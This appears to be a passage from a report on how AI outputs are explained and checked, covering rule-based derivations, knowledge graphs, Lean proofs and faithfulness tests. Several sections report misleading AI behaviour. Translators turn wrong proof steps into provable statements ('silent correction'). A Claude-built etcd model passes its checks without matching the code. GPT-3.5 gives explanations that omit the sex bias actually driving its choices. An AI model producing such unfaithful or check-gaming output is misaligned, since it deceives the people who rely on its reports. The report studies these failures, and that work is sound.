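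Keppens's remedy is to generate stories tailored to a particular purpose and audience. Hennessy and colleagues cite his example of jurors who acquit a defendant and then learn that he had previous convictions. The generated text is meant to relieve their guilt by arguing that the convictions don't make it any more likely that hard evidence against him exists. Hennessy and colleagues call this much more convincing than a list of probabilities.

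It probably is, but a court should be wary of software that selects explanations by how they will affect jurors. An explanation like the count of 10,000 nights would be better for the jurors because they could check the conclusion themselves. The defence could also dispute the numbers, as the owner of the house could when she thought of looters.

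## Knowledge graphs and rules: explanation by derivation

A doctor can also question a program that stores facts and rules instead of tables of probabilities. Its explanation is a derivation, the list of facts and rule applications that led to the conclusion. MYCIN, the 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, explained its conclusions this way, and many later systems followed its example.

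### What MYCIN could tell a doctor

MYCIN asked the doctor questions about her patient, and she could question it by typing WHY or HOW. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in *Methods for Generating Explanations* in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN replies that it is trying to find the category of the organism. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, a rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria.

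She types WHY again and learns that the category will help identify the organism. When she asks HOW MYCIN established that the organism is gram-negative, it displays "You said so" and cites her answer to question 11.

MYCIN took these answers from a record it made as it ran, which listed each goal, the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. Its explanations were faithful because it only had to look up what it had done and translate the rules into English, whereas a language model asked "why?" has to compose a new text.

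MYCIN's explanations were much less useful for teaching. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how Clancey's team built a tutoring program for medical students on MYCIN's rules and was surprised by how little the explanations helped students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but nobody had put that into MYCIN, so it could cite the rule but not explain why it was right. A doctor who knows the reason can also judge when to break the rule, for instance if a child might die without the drug.

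A student might also wonder why MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids. Often the only reason for such an order was that someone had entered one rule before the other.

Doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey writes that the justifications his team had once sought don't prove a rule correct. He now sees them as accounts, put together afterwards, that help people interpret and improve a rule.

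### One derivation, step by step

Many newer systems keep their facts in a knowledge graph. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (aspirin, inhibits, COX-1). Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt report in *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* that the largest graphs contain billions of facts. An ontology adds general statements about classes of things, such as that every platelet activator promotes clotting. A program called a reasoner combines the facts with the ontology and any further rules.

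Suppose the doctor wants to know whether aspirin reduces clotting, and the system has this rule:

reduces(D, clotting) ← inhibits(D, E), produces(E, S), promotes(S, clotting)

The arrow means "if", and the commas mean "and". The capital letters are variables, so the rule covers any drug D that inhibits an enzyme E that produces a substance S that promotes clotting. The reasoner looks for values that satisfy all three conditions and returns them with its conclusion (the biochemistry here is simplified):

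1. Aspirin inhibits COX-1, an enzyme (fact).
2. COX-1 produces thromboxane A2 (fact).
3. Thromboxane A2 is a platelet activator (fact).
4. Every platelet activator promotes clotting (ontology).
5. Thromboxane A2 promotes clotting (from 3 and 4).
6. Aspirin reduces clotting (from 1, 2 and 5, by the rule).

The derivation answers both of the doctor's questions. It lists what the reasoner used and gives her statements about the body that she can look up in a pharmacology textbook. The reasoner always reaches the same conclusion from the same facts and rules, so there is no random draw to explain.

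Researchers who work with ontologies have a stricter notion, which they call a justification, in a narrower sense than this report's. Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability*, define it as a set of statements J from which the conclusion α follows, although α does not follow from any smaller part of J:

J ⊨ α, and J′ ⊭ α for every proper subset J′ of J

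Statements 1 to 4 and the rule form such a set. Without statement 2, the rule's second condition fails and the reasoner can't reach the conclusion. The University of Texas at Austin's *Explanation* describes how a MYCIN-style program answers a "why not" question by reporting the first condition that failed. Here, the program would report that the graph lists nothing that COX-1 produces.

The failure doesn't mean that aspirin has no effect on clotting, because most knowledge graphs are incomplete and their users normally make the open-world assumption that a missing fact may still be true. Even after the deletion, the reasoner could derive the same conclusion if the graph also contained the facts that aspirin is an antiplatelet drug and that all such drugs reduce clotting.

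Suppose the doctor's patient also takes ibuprofen. Ibuprofen can occupy the part of COX-1 that aspirin has to reach, so aspirin taken soon afterwards may protect him less. Adding this to the graph doesn't change the conclusion, because the rule's conditions still hold and, in ordinary logic, adding a fact never invalidates a conclusion. The derivation is still valid, but it may mislead the doctor about this patient.

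The rule's author could add an exception, "unless the patient takes a drug that interferes with D". The reasoner then has to treat an unrecorded drug as one the patient doesn't take. If the patient bought the ibuprofen at a supermarket and nobody recorded it, the reasoner will still conclude that aspirin will work for him, and nothing in the six lines would prompt the doctor to ask about other drugs.

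### Predicting facts from vectors

People also use the term "knowledge-graph reasoning" for link prediction, which means guessing the facts that a graph lacks. Many link predictors don't apply rules at all. They give each entity and relation a vector and compute a score for each possible fact. One simple method uses

score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

where h, r and t are the vectors for the subject, relation and object, and the double bars stand for length. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, aspirin is at (1, 2) and "treats" is (2, 1), which add up to (3, 3). Headache is at (3.1, 2.9), so "aspirin treats headache" scores −0.14. Fracture is at (6, 1), so "aspirin treats fracture" scores −3.6. The program ranks headache higher.

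Real systems use much longer vectors and adjust them in training until the recorded facts score well. The numbers have no labels, just as inside a language model. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) calls the inability to trace such predictions a major limitation. Deleting a fact from the graph after training doesn't change the score, so finding out whether that fact mattered means retraining the model or estimating the effect. The doctor would be no better off than with a language model, even though the prediction came from a knowledge graph.

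### Rules learned from the graph

AnyBURL, a program from the University of Mannheim, is a compromise between hand-written rules and vectors. It takes random walks through a graph and turns the paths it finds into rules. In an example from *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025), Alice lives in the Netherlands, where the language is Dutch. Replacing the names with variables gives the rule that people speak the language of the country they live in.

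AnyBURL then estimates the rule's confidence, which is the share of its predictions that the graph already contains. If the rule predicts 100 facts and the graph contains 80 of them, the rule's confidence is 0.8, although some of the other 20 may also be true. When several rules predict the same fact, the simplest way to score the fact is to use the highest confidence among them.

The University of Mannheim's *AnyBURL* page gives an example from a graph of English words. AnyBURL explains why one verb belongs in a group with another by citing the recorded fact that the second belongs with the first, and the rule that this relation works in both directions. The rule was right in 533 of 572 cases, or 93 per cent. A reader can check both the fact and the rule.

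Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, measured how accurate AnyBURL is and how many of its rules it needs. They ran it for an hour on each of several standard graphs, including FB15k-237, which covers people, films, places and sports teams. They hid one end of each test fact and had the program rank the possible answers. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so if the right answers to two questions are ranked third and second, it is (1/3 + 1/2) / 2, or 0.42.

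Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, list results on the same graph for two well-known vector methods, ConvE and RotatE:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Right answer first | Right answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL, all rules | 0.332 | 24.7% | 50.7% |
| AnyBURL, a tenth of the rules | 0.327 | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| AnyBURL, a hundredth of the rules | 0.304 | 22.6% | 45.8% |
| ConvE | 0.32 | 24.0% | 49.0% |
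| RotatE | 0.34 | 24.1% | 53.3% |

The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, and both vector methods are several years old. Still, on this graph AnyBURL is at most slightly less accurate than those methods, and it can show the rule behind each prediction.

The whole model can be too large for a person to read. The full set for FB15k-237 has about 6 million rules, and even a hundredth of that is about 60,000. On the graph of English words, which has only 11 relations, Eiter and colleagues found that 64 rules, which a person could read in an afternoon, scored 0.418, compared with 0.496 for the full set of about 70,000.

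These smaller sets contain the rules that made the most correct predictions. When the researchers instead kept the 1 per cent of rules with the highest confidence, the score on FB15k-237 fell to 0.106, because many highly reliable rules rarely apply. An expert who approved only the rules she trusted most would therefore leave most questions unanswered. On another graph, *Large Language Model-Enhanced Symbolic Reasoning for Knowledge Base Completion* (2025) counted 116,938 AnyBURL rules and classed only 5 per cent as high-confidence.

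A learned rule may also be a poor reason for a prediction. AnyBURL learns some rules that have no conditions and predict the same answer for everybody, such as that a person speaks English. Citing such a rule would explain the prediction faithfully but give no evidence about Alice. The program's current version multiplies the confidence of these rules by 0.01, so they seldom decide a prediction.

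Some other systems learn blurred rules that mix several relations in different proportions, and a person has to extract sharp rules from them before reading them. When Johnson and colleagues did this for their own system, GLIDR, its mean reciprocal rank on a graph of family relationships fell from 0.90 to 0.66. The readable rules therefore only approximate the program that made the better predictions.

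One extracted rule was that X is Y's niece if X is also Z's niece, Y is X's aunt or uncle, and Y is Z's brother. The last condition excludes all aunts. A careful reader can spot that mistake in the rule, but it would be very hard to find in a list of vectors.

### Tying a language model to a graph

Developers connect language models to knowledge graphs partly to get answers that people can check. A typical system finds the entities in a question, retrieves paths that connect them and puts these paths into the prompt. The model then writes an answer and cites a path. If the doctor asks about aspirin and clotting, the prompt might contain the first three lines of the derivation.

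The software can also restrict what the model writes. Suppose the model has written "aspirin inhibits" and gives COX-1 a probability of 0.5, thrombin 0.3 and COX-2 0.2. If the graph has no link from aspirin to thrombin, the software sets thrombin's probability to zero and rescales COX-1 to 0.71 and COX-2 to 0.29. This guarantees that every cited path exists in the graph, but the path may not support the answer. For example, the model could cite the fact that aspirin treats headaches. The model also may not have used the path, since a model that learned about aspirin from its training data could give the same answer without one.

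Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) raised a similar objection in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*. They argued that an explanation from a separate knowledge base describes what a neural network should have learned, not what it did learn. Himmelhuber and colleagues tried to narrow this gap for a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. They learned symbolic descriptions from the network's own predictions and from the parts of each molecule that seemed to influence the network most, and proposed a score for how closely a description matches the network's decision process.

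Researchers can test a cited path as they would any other passage of a prompt, by changing it. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes an entity, a link or a larger piece of the retrieved path. In a medical example, it removes the entity "persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn", a dangerous lung condition, and separately the link "has risk factor". The graph also stores where its contents came from, so a user can trace an influential fact to its source.

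This is harder when the model can fall back on what it learned in training. *XGRAG* (2026), which describes similar tests, replaced the standard prompt of LightRAG, an existing retrieval system, because that prompt let the model use outside knowledge. The new prompt required brief answers based strictly on the retrieved context. This makes each fact's effect easier to measure, but the result applies to a model under those instructions. With the standard prompt, the same model might ignore the path.

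Suppose we run the doctor's system 50 times with the path and 50 times without it, and it answers that aspirin reduces clotting 48 times with the path and 47 times without (these figures are invented). The path made almost no difference to the answer, though it may still be an excellent justification for it. A better test would replace aspirin with a made-up drug that the model can't have read about. If the answer follows the path, and changes when the path changes, the model can use the graph, though this wouldn't show that it does so for aspirin.

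A developer who needs certainty can have the reasoner produce the answer and use the language model only to put it into words. The derivation is then faithful by design, but the system can answer only questions its facts and rules cover.

### What the graph doesn't contain

People have to build that coverage, which takes a lot of work. Cotovio, Jimenez-Ruiz and Pesquita (2023), in *What can knowledge graph alignment gain with Neuro-Symbolic learning approaches?*, write that experts often find it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to turn complex and continuous subjects into separate rules. Combining existing graphs saves some of the work, but someone has to establish which entries mean the same thing. For example, COX-1 is also called PTGS1. If one graph records what inhibits COX-1 and another records what PTGS1 produces, the reasoner can't join the two facts without a link between the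 names.

False facts are more dangerous than missing ones, because a reasoner treats a false triple like any other. If somebody had entered that paracetamol inhibits COX-1 as strongly as aspirin does, the doctor would get an equally tidy derivation for paracetamol. She could find the mistake by checking each line, but only if she had a reason to.

Some of her questions don't fit the relations. Aspirin also inhibits COX-2, which helps to produce prostacyclin, a substance that prevents clotting. With a rule like the first, but for substances that prevent clotting, the reasoner would conclude that aspirin increases clotting. Both derivations are valid, and which effect is stronger depends largely on the dose, which the relation "inhibits" doesn't record. Developers can attach doses or probabilities to facts, but the reasoner then has to calculate how they combine, much as a Bayesian network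 does. Whether this patient should take aspirin is an even harder question, because the doctor has to weigh a possible heart attack against the risk of bleeding.

Long derivations can also be hard to follow as a whole. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, note that MYCIN usually explained one rule at a time, so a user who wanted the overall argument had to call up every rule involved. They built a prototype that shortens a derivation to suit the reader. Their example has seven steps from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones, by way of bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. A reader who rates her expertise at 3 out of 10 gets only two of them unless she asks for more detail: the gland raises the calcium in the blood, and the calcium causes stones.

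The short version is much easier to follow, but it leaves out how uncertain the argument is. Each step has a strength between 0.5 and 1. MYCIN's method multiplies the strengths along a chain, which gives only about 0.22 for all seven steps.

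## Proofs and solvers: when the output carries its own justification

A conclusion reached through a chain of medical rules becomes less reliable with every uncertain step. In a mathematical proof, each step follows necessarily from earlier ones, so a proof with a million steps is as reliable as a proof with two. But a single mistake can invalidate a proof, and people are bad at finding one mistake in a million steps. A computer can check every step, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

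### A model proposes, a checker decides

Somebody states the claim in a formal language, in which every expression has one exact meaning. A language model then writes a proof in that language, and a program called a proof checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects the proof, the model tries again.

Lean is one such language, and this is a complete Lean theorem:

```
theorem larger (a b c : ℕ) (h1 : a > b) (h2 : b > c) : a > c :=
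  Nat.lt_trans h2 h1
```

The first line is the statement that for any natural numbers a, b and c (0, 1, 2 and so on), if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c. The two assumptions are labeled h1 and h2. The second line proves the statement using `Nat.lt_trans`, a theorem from Lean's library that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. Here h2 gives c < b and h1 gives b < a.

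Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, confirms that these pieces fit the library theorem and that the result, c < a, matches the statement being proved. If the model had written `h1 h2` instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof because the pieces would not have fitted.

The kernel makes no random draws. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model retry. If each independent draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid, the chance of getting at least one valid proof in 5,000 drafts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99 per cent. Sampling affects how long the search takes, but it doesn't make an accepted proof less certain.

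People still have to trust the kernel and the statement, and know what the proof assumes. A model could add an axiom (an assumption accepted without proof) that amounts to the conclusion, or prove an easier theorem without saying so. When Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reported two safeguards against these problems. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, a library that many mathematicians maintain.

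### Two cases from October 2026

3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, is to decide whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking a proposed setting is quick, but there are 2^n settings to try. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

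OpenAI proved this false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm that takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

where m is the number of conditions and O(…) hides constant factors. The exponent is n times a fraction that eventually drops below any constant c, which contradicts the hypothesis. It drops very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the hidden constant, the fraction is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and still 0.31 when n is 2^1024, which is far more variables than there are atoms in the observable universe. The algorithm also gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

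OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker time bound alongside the paper. Fortnow wrote that week that he hadn't verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. The Lean proof makes that assumption reasonable for someone who hasn't worked through the argument.

The other case concerns software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 programs built from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. They establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. No fuzz test could try all those inputs,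 because their number has more than 150 million digits.

The checker was the kernel of Rocq, another formal language. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions of the proofs. Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The libraries may still have bugs in parts that these tests don't reach, or bugs that don't cause a crash.

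Faults can also lie in what the proof assumes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib, a compression library, uncovered a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that compiled Lean programs rely on to run.

Claude's proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody is going to read them from beginning to end, and nobody needs to as long as people review what the proofs depend on. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar project at Google DeepMind, which verified the software behind the messaging app Signal. Its agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people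 have to trust. Those lines state the security properties and define what the processor's instructions do.

### What a proof leaves out

In terms of the doctor's two questions, a checked proof completely justifies the theorem but contains no information about how the model came to write it. The same text would justify the theorem just as well if a student had found it or the sampler had produced it by a fluke.

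Asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, Claude proved a different result about the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic lists Claude's paper and its formal proof, with Claude's explanation of how it arrived at the result as a separate document. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical at first and reached the result after some encouraging prompts. Those prompts belong in a causal explanation of the result but not in its proof. Claude's account of the discovery may be no more faithful than Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59.

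The checker does supply a small part of the causal explanation. If a system releases only proofs that pass, a proof's validity is part of the reason the user sees it rather than a failed draft. But the same is true of every proof the system releases, so validity can't explain why the model found this proof rather than another valid one.

### Proofs that show that, and proofs that show why

Aristotle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why. In his example, someone observes that the planets don't twinkle, assumes that whatever doesn't twinkle is near, and infers that the planets are near. The argument shows that they are near but not why, since Aristotle thought the planets don't twinkle because they are near, not the reverse.

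Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction between mathematical proofs. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. One proof, by induction, checks the formula for n = 1 and then shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

Another proof writes the numbers in a row from 1 to n and again underneath from n to 1. Every column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Lean would verify either proof, but many readers feel that the first merely forces them to accept the formula, while the second lets them see where it comes from. The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally don't explain what they prove, because one could just as well start from n = 5 and work both upwards and downwards. If both versions explained the formula, the case n = 1 would help to explain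 the case n = 5 and vice versa, which is circular. Others doubt that the difference lies in the proofs rather than in their readers.

Even a person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details, but Fortnow had none. He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

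A proof that nobody understands doesn't yet explain the theorem to anyone. Some proofs may still contain an explanation, as an unread textbook does, but others consist of a long search through cases, and a reader could study them for years without finding a reason why the theorem is true.

A checked proof still helps people who want to know why a theorem is true, because once they know that it is true, they can look for a better argument. Soon after OpenAI's refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that were meant to be simpler but gave a weaker time bound, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler refutation.

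### Letting a solver answer the question

Two systems from 2023, Faithful Chain-of-Thought and Logic-LM, applied a similar division of labour to more ordinary questions than proving theorems. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a language model translates the question into a mixture of plain language and code, and a conventional program runs the code to get the answer. In Logic-LM, the model translates the question into logical formulas, and a program called a solver works out what follows from them. If the solver can't process the formulas, the model uses the error message to revise them.

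In both systems the solver computes the answer from the translation, so the derivation produces the answer, as it does when a reasoner derives one from stored facts. But a language model writes the translation, which can be wrong.

Suppose a hospital's rule is that a patient may go home only if his electrocardiogram is normal. This patient's electrocardiogram is normal, and a nurse asks whether he may go home. The correct translation of the rule is

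home → normal

where the arrow means "if the first, then the second". Nothing about going home follows from this and "normal", since the patient may also have to meet other conditions. The solver should reply that it can't tell. But a model could easily write the rule the wrong way round:

normal → home

The solver then derives "home" in one valid step. The nurse gets a faithful account of how the system reached its answer, but the patient might still have a high fever.

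More recent systems use translation to check a model's chain of thought. They turn each written step into a Lean statement and try to prove it. This can go wrong in a subtle way, as Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, demonstrate with a deliberate mistake. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 9 × 5, or 45. They gave a translation model called Kimina a version that said 51 instead. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the resulting Lean statement:

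```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. Since the assumption can never be true, anything follows from it, including the incorrect figure of 51, and the kernel will accept a proof. When Kimina used the correct figure of 45, it had let x be any real number.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction, because the translation turns a wrong step into a true statement. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to maths problems, had a language model introduce an error into each, and tested eight translators. All four models trained specifically for translation often turned wrong steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, was also the most prone to this. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7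 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it less often. The researchers suspect that training on correct Lean proofs teaches models to repair mistakes.

*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs, found errors concentrated in the same place. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean can't express such a product, so the software kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it, which removed the error the student needed to hear about.

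A translation can also be true but mean something different from the original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses a theorem that certain functions have a highest point, one at least as high as every other. If a translator swaps "there is a point" and "for every point", the theorem becomes "for every point, there is a point at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Such failures are common in harder material. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system whose translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks 89.5 per cent of the time, though only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original.

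One partial remedy is to have the prover also try to prove the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions. In Kimina's example, it would prove that 3^(x+2) is not 51, which would expose the impossible assumption. But this would not have caught the hospital's reversed rule, because that rule doesn't contradict itself. To catch that error, someone who knew the hospital's policy would have to read the translation.

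### Which questions can go into logic

Formal languages suit questions whose terms already have exact meanings, as in mathematics and much of programming. Even there, an obvious statement can be hard to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a computation that only compares bits and combines the results. Any specialist can see that it runs in a reasonable time, but proving this in Lean for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is very complicated.

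With software, someone also has to decide what "correct" means. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. Its designer might want items to come out in the order they went in, or might care more that no part of the program ever blocks another. Proving one property does not prove the other. The formal model also has to match the real program. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced a published paper's description of the general method. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

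The doctor's patient is harder still. Lean will readily accept a proof that he has heart disease:

```
theorem diagnosis (FlatST Male HeartDisease : Prop)
    (rule : FlatST → Male → HeartDisease)
    (h1 : FlatST) (h2 : Male) : HeartDisease :=
  rule h1 h2
```

`Prop` marks the three names as statements that may be true or false. The proof applies the rule to the two findings, and the kernel confirms that the conclusion follows. The kernel would also accept the proof if `HeartDisease` were replaced with `Immortal` throughout, because the check doesn't depend on what the names mean. All the medical content is in the rule, and the rule is false, since the 63-year-old man in the sample records had a flat ST slope but no heart disease.

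No true rule of this form will settle the diagnosis, because the patient's findings only make heart disease more or less likely. A proof could confirm the arithmetic of a Bayesian network, but not the probabilities in its tables. Some terms also require judgement, since someone has to decide whether what the patient describes counts as non-anginal pain before writing it into a formula.

The clinic's own policies are easier, because the clinic decides what they mean. If its policy is to refer every man over 40 with a flat ST segment for a scan, a proof can show that the policy requires a scan for this patient, provided somebody has read his electrocardiogram correctly.

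## How explanations are tested, and what the tests can show

No checker like Lean's kernel exists for explanations of a neural network. Researchers can't look up the true reasons for an output and compare them with the stated ones, so they test explanations indirectly. They can delete the words an explanation names, scramble the model, or plant a cause that a good explanation should find. They can also test whether explanations help people make better decisions.

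### Deleting the words that supposedly mattered

Engineers who delete a phrase from a prompt to score it can use the same step to test an explanation that names the phrase. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures:

comprehensiveness = P(y | x) − P(y | x without r)

sufficiency = P(y | x) − P(y | r alone)

Here x is the input, y is the model's answer and r is the set of words that the explanation picks out. In an invented example, the model gives "heart disease" a probability of 0.60 when it reads the full input, 0.25 when the words "flat ST segment" are removed, and 0.50 when it reads only those words. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the words, 0.35, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only them, 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. Despite the similar name, a sufficiency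 near zero is a much weaker requirement than the one for a minimal sufficient reason.

Deleting almost any words can change a model's output, so DeYoung and colleagues compared each method with choosing words at random. When a model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, comprehensiveness was 0.437 for LIME, 0.105 for the model's attention weights and 0.081 for random words.

On reports of clinical trials, the attention weights agreed quite well with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, scoring 0.506 out of 1, compared with 0.014 for random words. But deleting the words with the most attention left the model's confidence unchanged. The attention weights were therefore plausible but not faithful, although this model was poor at the task and may not have relied on much in the text.

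### Scrambling the model

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, still produced nearly the same map of a bird after this had destroyed what the network had learned about birds. Maps based on the plain gradient changed. With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible in the maps, but the pixels marked as counting for and against the answer had changed.

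In another check, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize its training pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced maps much like those of the methods that failed. A heat map can evidently look right just because it traces the object's outline.

Failing these checks does not necessarily discredit a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

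Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which extract readable features from language models. In many settings, features from a network with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as features from a trained one. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a feature affects the model's output. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features inside Haiku gave better evidence because it changed the model's answer.

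Checking whether an explanation changes when the model's weights are randomized is almost useless for explanations that the model writes itself. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so its explanation is bound to change even if the original was unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues made a more demanding comparison by swapping in an explanation from another trained model.

### Planting a cause

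Researchers can also test explanations in cases where they have arranged to know the right answer in advance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes how to do this with images. The experimenter first reassigns the labels so that the original content of the pictures no longer predicts the labels well, then adds a watermark that does. A model that classifies the new pictures accurately must be using the watermark, so a good explanation must identify the watermark.

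Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did the same with text. In one version, they inserted two made-up codes, #0 and #1, into film reviews, and whichever came first determined the label. They trained a model on a mix of these and ordinary reviews, then tested it on new reviews that all contained the codes to confirm that it had learned the trick. Across all datasets and tricks, such models were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked whether each attribution method ranked the codes at the top.

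Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple tricks, and small differences in set-up had a large effect. In an ordinary film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score and two others gave it the lowest. As in the dispute over SHAP, some of that disagreement may come from different definitions of importance. Different definitions can't explain disagreement about a planted code, because every definition should rank the code first.

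Researchers can also test measures of faithfulness by planting known causes in a model. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made two versions of a model, one with the false information that Berlin is the capital of France and the other with the false information that London is. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "Because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, so a good measure should score it higher for the first.

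In an experiment on two small models, all seven measures tested often did no better than chance. This result is worrying, though the scoring is harsh. A measure gets no credit for a tie, which puts yes-or-no measures at a disadvantage, and measures with a continuous scale did better. One of the seven was a form of simulatability in which observers predicted the answer that the explanation accompanied. The normalized simulatability gain of Mayne and colleagues instead uses predictions about a different case, so this experiment did not test it.

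### The assumptions behind the tests

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies three assumptions that tests of faithfulness rely on, without necessarily endorsing them.

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
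- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models violate all three assumptions, and that existing tests are therefore unsuitable for the explanations these models write. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, which undermines the model assumption. Removing a comma can change an answer, so inputs that seem similar to a person may differ for the model. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, it may still classify the sentiment of a review that no longer contains any words expressing sentiment.

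The objection about randomness applies to any test that compares one answer with one other answer, but not to tests that compare probabilities, as the erasure formulas do, or average over many runs. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified nurse from a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. The researchers then swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else. If sex had played no part, GPT-3.5 should still have chosen the 26-year-old, now a man, about 74 times, but it chose him 30 times. Sampling noise cannot plausibly account for a drop of 44 points. The explanations cited age, skills and personality, and none of the 200 mentioned sex.

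Matton and colleagues define faithfulness using such averages. For each concept in a question, such as age or sex, they estimate how much changing it shifts the distribution of answers and how often the explanations cite it. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two estimates.
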